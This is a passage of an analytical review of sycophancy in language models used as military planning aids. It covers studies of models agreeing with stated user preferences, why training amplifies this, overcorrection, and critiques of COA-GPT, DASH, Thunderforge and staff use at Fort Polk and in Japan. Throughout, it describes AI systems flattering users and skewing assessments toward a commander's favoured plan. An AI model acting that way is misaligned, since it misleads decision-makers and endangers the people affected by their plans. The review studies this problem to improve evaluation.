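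The earlier study *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles increased agreement by 16% to 45% in three models, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. A planning aid that has learned over months that the commander dislikes river bridges would have such a profile, and the planner wouldn't see it in the day's prompt. The user's openness to disagreement also seems to matter. Without any profile, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who signalled that they didn't want objections, compared with 14.0% of messages from the people most open to them.

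### When models overcorrect

Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy, and some newer models now agree less when the user signals a preference. Parikh found that, compared with a plain question, adding "right?" to a choice made older models in most families agree slightly more and newer ones agree less. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less. This might look like learned resistance to users who seek approval.

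But the same models still agreed when the user stated the same preference in other words. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when the user said "right?" and 48 points more when the user said "I've settled on it". These models would pass a test that used only "right?", or even be marked as too critical, though "the commander has settled on the north" might still make them much more likely to agree.

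The size and even the direction of the "right?" effect also depended on how Parikh worded the neutral question. Naming both options lowered the rate of yes answers from 48% to 31%, while asking "should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71%. The average effect of "right?" was −7 points against the original wording, −1 when the question named both options and −17 with "should I". Studies that measure leading effects on planning therefore need more than one neutral prompt.

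Overcorrecting for sycophancy can also make a model ignore good information. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. Models then followed both the user and reliable sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 among frontier models). *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models that had simply learned to distrust users rejected many of these corrections. The study's own training method, which rewards better reasoning, kept acceptance of the corrections between 64.8% and 79.6% in three older models while reducing sycophancy.

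Another training method gives separate rewards for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence supplied. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, applied it to five models and cut sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer. A brigade can't retrain its planning aid, but whoever buys one could ask for test results on both resistance to pressure and faithfulness to evidence.

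### Why models follow the user

The usual explanation is that human raters reward agreement. Developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues compared 15,000 pairs of rated answers on 23 features and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

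Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in the ratings can grow. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y):

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β r(y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the odds of endorsing rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e, about 0.68, which is a 40% chance. With β = 2 the chance is 65%. If corrections score one point more instead, the same training with β = 1 cuts it to about 8%. And if the model starts out endorsing the claim only 1% of the time, the bias lifts this to less than 3%. The effect is therefore largest where the model wasn't sure to begin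 with.

The researchers tested the prediction with existing reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. As the researchers drew more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. This is good experimental evidence for the mechanism, but corrections still scored higher on most of the prompts.

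Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the bias in three large sets of human choices and found it weak. People chose the more agreeable answer 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. They found more direct evidence of the bias in automated grading, where a language model replaces the human rater. They wrote grading rules for 20 virtues, such as supportiveness, and trained a small model on rules that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points on average. However, they had picked those virtues because they were likely to raise it, and among 20 virtues picked at random, some raised it and others lowered it.

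Sycophancy may also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. People often go along with whoever they are writing to, and a model that imitates such text could learn to do the same. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked models through every stage of fully open training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in this first stage and the next, when models imitate curated examples of good answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had earlier found that sycophancy increased with both model size and training to follow instructions.

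Separating the different behaviours makes these findings easier to reconcile. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that deferring to an answer suggested in the prompt can appear very early, while abandoning a correct answer just because a user challenges it is largely absent until later training. Parikh also compared four open models before and after later training, which made all of them agree more with a stated choice. The effect of the stated choice rose most sharply in one model, from 19 points to 42, during a stage that used preferences between answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that counting changed answers confuses how strongly a claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Later training mainly changes the firmness. The timing is therefore fairly well supported, but it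 doesn't show that models learn the habit from deferential writing.

The remaining explanation is that models learn to use whatever is in the prompt and give a user's opinion too much weight. The strongest evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues' study of in-context updating. In two small open models, they identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to following a user's false claims, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A separate search for weights involved in accepting reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000.

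All three causes can operate at once, and they may not produce the same kind of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism that makes models follow a user's false claims also makes them overpraise the user's work. A model comparing a commander's preferred plan with others could do both. Training it to reject false claims about the enemy could therefore leave it just as likely to overpraise the northern ford.

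### What carries over to planning

Most of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, so researchers can count mistakes. A staff comparing crossings has no answer key, but a leading effect can be measured without knowing which crossing is best. The decisions in Parikh's study had no right answer either, and nearly every model's answers still shifted. It is reasonable to expect many models to favour a COA more when the prompt says the commander has chosen it.

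The size of that effect is unknown. A 24-point rise in how often a model answers yes does not imply an equal rise in a plan's estimated chance of success. Test prompts also contain little besides the question and the opinion, while a planning prompt may include an intelligence summary, engineers' reports and a map description. This evidence might outweigh one remark about the ford, or, since much of it is ambiguous, it might give the model more ways to justify what the commander wants. The second possibility is hard to dismiss given the results on uncertain answers.

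In most of the tests, the preference is also plainly irrelevant, such as a user's liking for the poem being judged, or comes from someone with no special knowledge. A commander who prefers a crossing site may be drawing on experience. Letting that preference into the assessment still risks counting it twice, but none of these experiments measured how commanders would read such an assessment.

A planning aid has to obey "do not use the southern bridge" and disregard "I like the northern crossing", possibly in the same sentence. Researchers have tested whether models resist opinions and whether they question claims embedded in tasks. The largest gap is that none of these studies required a model to follow one part of a paragraph strictly while ignoring another. Botas and colleagues' results give some reason for pessimism, since the models accepted more of the user's assumptions when they had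 a task to carry out.

A closer experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give a model the same three workable COAs, with the same limits and intelligence, and change only which one the commander favours. They would include a version with no preference and repeat each version many times. Officers who don't know which version they are reading would then count the risks listed for each COA. The researchers would also vary the deadline and the evidence, to check whether a model that ignores the commander's preference ignores other changes too.

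## Tests of AI systems that draft courses of action

Researchers and armed forces have tested several AI systems that draft courses of action (COAs). The input to these systems is much more like a commander's guidance than a quiz question is. The tests could therefore show whether a planning aid evaluates a commander's ideas or just follows them, but only if some of those ideas are bad.

COA-GPT is the best documented of these systems. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory built it around GPT-4 Turbo, and Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published its prompts, the feedback it received and the scoring rule in *COA-GPT*. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models plan. The test's design is still worth examining because later tests seem to have the same gap.

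### A river crossing in StarCraft II

The test used a scenario called Operation TigerClaw, which runs in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A task force of 16 units, more than half of them tanks, had to cross a river from west to east and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The enemy had 17 units. The game's built-in AI moved them to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fired on anything that came within range. An enemy aviation unit patrolled between the crossings.

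The model received the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. Some versions also received a map image, which GPT-4 Vision processed. The model then gave each friendly unit a single order, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The unit followed that order until the battle ended. The score was

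10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost)

Goecks and Waytowich generated five COAs for each version of the system and simulated each COA ten times. They compared the results with those of earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, and with those of a human expert who played it 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than any earlier program. The strongest of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. Scores rose with each of two rounds of feedback, and the best version scored within 3.4% of the human expert. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the baselines. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the human and the earlier programs could keep changing their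 orders during the battle.

The 50 simulations per version are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials would be, because each average depends largely on five plans. The game is mostly deterministic, so running the same plan again gives nearly the same result, and most of the variation came from differences between the plans.

### What the prompts asked for

The model received a mission text with instructions to move the force across the river "via multiple bridges", destroy all hostile forces and then seize the objective. One of the COAs it produced, shown as a sample in the paper, is titled "Operation Multiple Bridges" and secures bridgeheads at several places.

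The model correctly followed the mission text, but its plan is not evidence that several crossings are better than one. A commander who had forgotten the wording of the mission could easily mistake the title for the system's own idea. Goecks and Waytowich could have tested whether several crossings are better by deleting those three words, generating new plans and comparing the scores. If the new plans had massed the tanks at one bridge and scored higher, the problem would have been the commander's choice of method.

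The scoring rule makes it even harder to tell a good plan from one that merely follows instructions. The mission text included instructions to cross bridges and destroy the enemy, and the score awarded points for both but none for seizing the final objective. A model that simply followed the text would therefore score well, whether or not it had any tactical judgement.

A different problem is that the output template asks the model to justify each COA before it has given any unit an order or seen a simulation. The model first writes an overview, then a name, then the orders for each unit. The overview must explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. In doctrine, these are tests that a COA can fail, but a model asked to explain why its plan is feasible will normally produce an explanation. Writing the overview first may help by giving the model an outline to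 work from, but the template has no place to list the COA's weaknesses.

Each prompt in the experiments was also for only one COA. The model still had to explain how this COA differed significantly from the others, although the prompt included no others. The template is better than doctrine in one respect, because it defines "suitable" as able to accomplish the mission, without also requiring compliance with the guidance.

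None of these explanations affected the published scores, which came from the simulation, but they could affect a commander using the system. According to the system prompt, commanders will refine the COAs and "pick their favorite one". The simulation runs only after the commander has approved a final version. This reverses the Army's process, in which wargaming comes before the decision, and leaves the commander to choose based on a map, a name and a summary that argues for the plan.

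### Two rounds of useful feedback

To keep the comparison fair, every course of action in the feedback experiments received the same two instructions. The first was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout unit to the northern bridge, split the other ground units into two groups, and advance those groups on the two enemy artillery units.

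Together, these instructions gave all 16 units a task. Two attacked the enemy aviation, one scouted, and 13 advanced on the artillery. The model still had to decide which group each unit joined and write valid commands, but the human had supplied most of the plan. The higher scores therefore show mainly that the human had good ideas and that the model could carry them out. The plans also became more consistent, as one would expect when they all followed the same detailed instructions.

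Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT followed the commander's intent. The maps of the revised plans show units going where the feedback sent them. But the feedback described a method, and the model never had to work out or apply the intent behind it, which Goecks and Waytowich interpret as air superiority in the first round. Following instructions is useful in a planning aid, and it was less certain in 2024 than it is now. The model never received a bad instruction, so the experiment could not show what it would do with one.

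### An experiment with harmful feedback

Researchers could test this with the same scenario. They would start from the same set of initial COAs and give each one several kinds of feedback in separate conversations.

| Feedback | Example | What a good planning aid would do |
|---|---|---|
| Useful order | "Both aviation units attack the enemy aviation." | Follow it |
| Harmful order | "Keep both aviation units on the west bank." | Follow it and warn of the likely cost |
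| Harmful preference | "I like the idea of keeping the aviation back." | Give the same estimates as without the remark |
| Irrelevant request | "Give the plan a shorter name." | Leave the units' orders alone |

The researchers would first need to write and simulate plans that follow the harmful order to confirm that it does harm, because keeping the aviation back might save units and raise the score.

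Besides the final score, testers would need to measure whether the model warned the commander about a harmful order and how accurately it predicted the result. The model should obey such an order if it is lawful, even though obeying will lower its score. To record these measures, the template would need a field for objections, and the model would need to estimate each plan's score before the simulation.

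Suppose a plan that keeps the aviation back scores 90 in simulation. The model predicts 100 when the prompt presents the plan as another planner's draft, and 150 when the prompt says the commander likes it. The plan is the same in both prompts, so the commander's approval accounts for the 50-point difference. The simulated score shows that the first prediction is 10 points too high and the second is 60 points too high.

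Testing more plans would be better than running the same plan more times, since repeated runs differ so little. The researchers should also hide some of the enemy's positions in part of the test. COA-GPT was given the position of every enemy unit, so a commander's claim that the enemy was weak in the north would have been easy to check. General-purpose models tend to follow users more when their confidence in an answer is low, so complete information may make a planning aid look more independent than it would be in a headquarters.

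### Gallitelli's criticism

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, criticises COA-GPT mainly for what its score leaves out. He compares its count of enemy losses to the body count that the United States used to measure progress in Vietnam under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. Units exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors, and the figures were a poor guide to the enemy's determination. He cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

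The scoring rule can give the same score to plans that few commanders would consider equally good. If 14 units cross and the task force destroys 10 enemy units and loses 11 of its own, the score is 10 × (14 + 10 − 11) = 130. If nine cross and the task force destroys seven and loses three, the score is also 130. The task force has five units left after the first plan and 13 after the second.

The comparison with Vietnam is less convincing when it comes to honest reporting. In Vietnam, people who wanted to please their superiors supplied the numbers, while in COA-GPT the game counts the losses itself. A wish to please could affect the written overview, but Gallitelli does not examine that part of the prompt. Goecks and Waytowich also needed a score they could compare with those of earlier programs in the same scenario, and they did not present it as a general measure of success in war.

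Gallitelli also objects that the simulated battle contains almost no uncertainty. The system knows where every unit is, and orders have predictable effects. He warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulated world but fail in the real one. Precise scores may also lead commanders to underestimate whatever the system can't measure, such as morale or the reaction of civilians. Because each unit receives only one order, the plan cannot adapt when the enemy does something unexpected.

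Gallitelli's proposed "COA-GPT 2.0" would represent incomplete information with probabilities and attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each COA. It would keep revising the plan during the operation, or prepare rules for likely contingencies in advance. He has not built or tested it. A range would be harder to mistake for a verdict than a single score would, but the probabilities could still be too favourable to the commander's plan if the model's prompt included the commander's preference when it estimated them.

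He comes closer to that problem in discussing training and doctrine, where he notes that the way people phrase queries can introduce bias and calls for a procedure for when the human and the machine disagree. But he also sees an advantage in letting a staff generate dozens of COAs and select the one most aligned with the commander's intent. That works if alignment means achieving the purpose and end state, but if the intent also names a method, the staff could end up choosing the plan that follows that method most closely.

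### Later designs

South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) present a more complete design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They assign AI techniques to each step from mission analysis to the choice of a course of action. They have not tested the system and leave validation by simulation to future work, so the paper can show only where a commander's preference might enter.

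The main inputs are the higher headquarters' order and current information about the enemy. A language model extracts the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, along with the tasks they have assigned. These inputs don't include the planning commander's own remarks, so a preference voiced at a briefing is less likely to influence the system. But the higher commander may also have described a method for carrying out the mission, and the model would treat that method as part of the mission.

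The design also mixes facts with limits. One of its examples of mission analysis lists "river flowing from east to west" as a constraint. Engineers may be able to bridge a river, but only a commander can lift a ban on crossing it. A system that stores both as constraints could later treat the river as forbidden ground, or treat the ban as a practical difficulty to work around.

An AI wargame would compare the COAs by playing each one against the enemy's most likely action, but not the most dangerous one, and estimating its chance of success and expected losses. Park and his co-authors would train the wargame partly on COAs that officers had judged best in tactical discussions. If those officers tended to choose what their commanders liked, the wargame could learn the same preferences, and removing the commander's name from the prompt would not help. The design does require the system to explain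 in which phase of the battle each COA gained or lost its advantage, so a staff could challenge specific parts of the assessment.

*IFPV* (2026) describes a system, tested in simulation, in which several models with separate roles turn the commander's intent into actions for individual platforms. An adversarial simulation then checks the plan. Mission success was 19.4% higher, and average operational cost 41.7% lower, than when a language model wrote the plan in one step. A simulated opponent is a better check than a written argument that the plan is feasible, because the commander's preferences don't affect what the opponent does. But these figures compare two ways of carrying out an intent, and don't measure whether the system would notice that the intent itself was bad.

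### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft. It was meant first for the U.S. commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

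IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes agents that critique war plans from the viewpoints of different military domains and point out weaknesses that human planners may have missed. This role is more promising than COA-GPT's because the agents' task is to find fault. Their critiques still may not be independent, because agents that all receive the same guidance may accept the same mistaken premise, as parallel human teams can.

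The Indo-Pacific command tried some of these tools in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) identifies the event as Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise in which the headquarters and its subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. An exercise like this would suit testing the critics. Organisers could plant the same flaw in two copies of a plan, state in only one copy that the commander supports the plan, and count how often the critics find the flaw in each.

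Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that mentions the same eBook, makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality, in a test by an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

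Mission analysis is one of seven steps in both the Army and joint planning processes. If it takes 30% of a staff's planning time, finishing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by about 11%. The Defense Innovation Unit appears to have published no account of the test, so the number of teams, the guidance they received and how evaluators judged quality remain unknown. The 36% figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. Even if it is accurate, a staff that finishes mission analysis faster can still adopt a commander's mistaken view of the problem.

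### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) compared software with military personnel on short tactical problems. In DASH-2, people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general as saying that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

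The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained errors. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70% validity, which was one algorithm's rate before a proposed adjustment, 90 of those 300 would be invalid. No staff could check them all in the time the software had saved, and a commander who already favoured a course of action would very likely find support for it among them.

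Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools for DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for people, who typically took around 19 minutes. The account gives no figures for the other tools.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human participants under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational planning staffs, and that generating COAs was one of 13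 steps towards an executable plan. DASH-3 also cannot show whether developers had fixed the kind of weather error seen in DASH-2, because people simulated the weather by hand.

In DASH-3, people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of data on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. That is an advantage when the briefing contains a deadline, but these tools will also retain a passing remark about which option the commander likes.

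The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and "translated all the narratives" in the briefing so that its software could use them. If this included the commander's intent, someone at the company had to decide what each sentence meant, including whether "use the northern route if possible" was a limit or a preference. The tool's output would then depend on that person's reading as well as on the tool's own analysis. The public accounts also don't establish that every tool used a language model, so the 97% can't be attributed to language models in general.

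Both accounts treat the commander's intent as a fixed standard. Henley describes the goal as finding actions that align with it, and neither account mentions a briefing in which the intent was unwise or rested on a false belief. A COA could therefore count as valid because it served the commander's intent well, even if that intent was wrong. The organisers already write the briefing, so with little extra work they could give half the teams an intent based on a damaged airfield being open, while the data tables show it closed. They would then count how many people, and how many tools, flagged the contradiction before planning to land aircraft there.

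## Reports and warnings from military users

Neither the tests of COA-GPT nor the Air Force experiments gave a system a bad idea from a commander to evaluate. Officers who use language models in a headquarters presumably do this sometimes by accident. Several have written about their experience and describe things a test leaves out, such as what a hurried staff does with a well-written draft. But they write about their own units, and none of them ran the same task with and without the commander's preference or counted how often a model's output supported a preference that turned out to be bad. A staff could easily miss such a case, because the output would look like further agreement with the commander.

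Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) gave a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Officials were probably counting different things, since one week's users can hardly outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Neither figure shows how many of these people plan operations, and people also use the platform for back-office work. The department intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

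The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software, is closer to operations. It has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran. Choosing what to strike is a different task from comparing courses of action (COAs), so this example is little evidence of how a model would treat a commander's favourite plan.

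### Three orders at Fort Polk

The Modern War Institute at West Point published the most detailed account of a tactical staff using AI, written by three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their staff used AI tools in the military decision-making process and produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. This pace left subordinate units two thirds of the available time, as the Army requires.

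At the start, the tools did clerical work. One extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a warning order so they could begin preparing. Another drafted the mission analysis for the staff to correct. If these drafts came mainly from the division's documents, the brigade commander's preferences had little chance to affect them.

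The plans officer developed the courses of action (COAs) by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking a model for options. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer spent 20 minutes talking through a defensive operation on a headset, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A tool transcribed the talk, and 30 minutes later a model had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The staff also did not let models set the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders.

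Under this division of labour, people choose the COA before the model writes anything about it, so the model cannot bias the choice. The commander's own preference still can, because the commander was at the map when they chose. The captains consider the commander's influence proper because, in Army doctrine, the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. They do not describe wargaming the concept or comparing it with an alternative.

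A draft order can also make an untested concept look finished. If a plans officer says, "We should have the last battalion over by about four, if the ford holds," a model's draft might read "2nd Battalion completes crossing by 0400". The draft meets the staff's request but omits the doubt about the ford. It would read the same if the staff had wargamed the crossing and engineers had measured the water, so a commander who reads it an hour after the discussion could easily assume that they had.

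The draft was ready before the thirteenth hour, which left the staff about ten hours to test the concept. The captains say they spent the time they saved understanding the problem and assessing the plan. This is the best argument for working this way, but they give no example of a concept that the staff changed or dropped as a result.

The drafts contained wrong unit designations, phase lines (lines on the map for coordinating movement) in reverse order, and plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, enough to make a brigade miss a dawn deadline. The captains call this "hidden confidence", because a model writes wrong statements as fluently as right ones. They say the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as validated.

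An officer can catch each of these errors by looking something up or doing a calculation. A commander's false belief is harder to catch. If the plans officer says the enemy holds the north weakly, an accurate draft will repeat the claim, and a section chief who checks the draft against the transcript will find nothing wrong.

The captains report the size of the travel-time errors but not their direction, which could help explain them. If the estimates were too long about as often as they were too short, the model was probably just bad at the calculation. If most errors made the chosen plan look faster, and the same model made no such errors for other plans, its estimates may have been biased towards the choice given in its input.

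The errors a staff catches also don't show how many it misses. A staff could estimate this by having two officers check the same draft separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they have found 14, so about one remains. But the formula works only if the two officers overlook errors independently. If both heard the commander call the ford shallow, both may overlook that claim, and the estimate will be too low for errors that come from the commander.

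The executive officer came closer to testing the plan by having a model generate hard questions about it. One question was what the brigade's biggest vulnerability would be during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions. Another was what would happen to the plan for artillery and other fires if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The executive officer had the staff answer these questions in a meeting, so confident wording from the model could not settle them.

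Both of these questions are about weak points in a given plan. They are useful once the commander has chosen, but the answers would not show that a different crossing was better. The captains do not report how many questions led to a change in the plan.

They also say that they worked significantly faster than most brigade staffs, but they give no figures for the other staffs and do not assess how good the orders were. Their tools ran on an unclassified network with a reliable connection, which a brigade at war may not have.

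### Campaign planning in Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes using models on a larger and vaguer problem in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). The task was a campaign plan for a headquarters that has to handle military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The planners mostly used Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks. They also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

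The models kept producing descriptions of the command's roles and missions that were coherent and easy to defend. Each failed in a different place, usually because it put one role above the others. More generally, Denzel finds that models are good at producing evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort. Such plans look complete but don't specify which objective should give way when two conflict.

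Suppose a brigade commander wants to cross by dawn, lose few soldiers and keep the town intact. A model could write an order that gives each aim a clear paragraph and states that the plan balances all three. If the brigade finds at three in the morning that it can cross by dawn only by accepting heavy losses, it can't tell from the order which aim matters more.

This failure differs from sycophancy because the model isn't following anybody's preference. The two could combine if the guidance leaves the priorities open and the model sets them based on praise for the northern ford, but Denzel did not test this.

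He has, however, seen staffs treat coherent recommendations from a model as "an acceptable stand-in for decision". This is testimony that staffs can end a discussion too early because of text from a model. He does not say how many staffs did this, what they were planning or what happened afterwards. He acknowledges that staffs wrote balanced plans to avoid hard choices long before they had language models, so it's unclear how much worse the models make the problem.

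The planners in Japan avoided this problem by comparing the models' drafts. A new draft took little effort, so they could generate several and look for where each failed. They then recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, rather than choose a single description. A staff that had asked only for a polished version of the commander's first idea would probably have received one, with no sign that the idea was flawed.

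Denzel thinks better prompts and data cannot solve this, because a commander has to set priorities that the data do not contain. That is true of value judgments, such as how many casualties an earlier crossing is worth, but a model can still help find conflicts between the commander's aims. A planner can ask it which aims are incompatible and how much pursuing each would set back the others, then take the answer to the commander.

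### One story and two exercises

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in *Military Strategy Magazine*, opens with a scene in a U.S. command post in Europe. An AI called ARGUS detects a drone swarm over the Baltics, reports 98.7% confidence, and gives an officer 60 seconds to authorise an attack. The article states that the scene is fiction, so neither the scene nor its invented percentages are evidence about any real system.

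The evidence comes from two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network in at least the first exercise.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players noticed this only after half an hour of play. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

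No commander had steered Donovan towards this plan, so the incident shows people deferring to a model rather than sycophancy by the model. But such deference would make a sycophantic answer more harmful. If a model endorses the northern ford because the commander likes it, an officer who thinks the water is too deep has to contradict both the commander and the model. The evidence is one remark by one player, and nobody compared the team's response with how it would have treated a human adviser's flawed plan.

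In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training developed a U.S. response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan addressed Taiwan, which the scenario and the students' papers had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to unprecedented possibilities. One omission by a model now several generations old cannot support such a general claim, especially when the students missed the same thing.

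The answer omitted what the prompt had omitted. If a commander's guidance never mentions the southern bridge, a model could leave it out of its answer, even if the commander has expressed no preference. Comparing the model's answers with and without "I like the northern crossing" in the prompt would not detect this, because both prompts would omit the bridge.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They also cite earlier trials with U.S. Army North staff, in which language models were unreliable at calculation and reasoning about geography. The wrong travel times at Fort Polk fit that finding.

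### Warnings from China and India

The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports the newspaper's concern that models could validate choices already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. This is very close to the danger of a commander's preferred COA. The passages in Liu's report show that the worry extends beyond Western armed forces, but they add no data, and their argument is based on how developers train models rather than on a Chinese exercise where this happened.

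Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, describes a feedback loop in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, published in the journal of the United Service Institution of India. The loop starts when planners build their assumptions about an enemy into a system, which then learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions. The system can still generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes that commanders don't read. Busy commanders accept whatever fits doctrine because only departures from it need justifying. Each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.

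Srivatsan adds that sycophancy amplifies this loop. The two may plausibly reinforce each other, but they can also have opposite effects. If a commander favours an unorthodox plan, a bias toward doctrine will make the model's output less favourable to the plan, while sycophancy will make it more favourable. And if a model rates an enemy attack as unlikely because of old data, removing the commander's preference from the prompt would not correct the rating, because it does not depend on that preference.

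The war against Iran is Srivatsan's main evidence. He says a strike hit a school because targeting systems relied on satellite images taken nine years before the site, once a Revolutionary Guard complex, became a school. Systems at Central Command also suggested about 42 targets an hour, which left people little time to think about each one. A single reviewer handling them in turn would have had about 86 seconds per target, though several working in parallel would have had longer. The first case is a problem with data and the second with human oversight, and both could happen without a model that tells commanders what they want to hear.

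Srivatsan's claim about sycophancy is more specific. He states that planning tools aligned with commanders' preferences favoured scenarios in which Iran limited its escalation, and put the alternatives in annexes. His only source is a blog post from the Cato Institute, a U.S. think tank, entitled "A Strategic Failure in Iran". An investigator would need the prompts, the scenarios the tools produced, and a second run without the commanders' preferences to establish the claim, and Srivatsan provides none of these. He also says that data from 2015 to 2024 consistently suggested that Iran would rely on proxies and avoid direct economic warfare. A model trained on those data could have underestimated Iran without any information about commanders' preferences.

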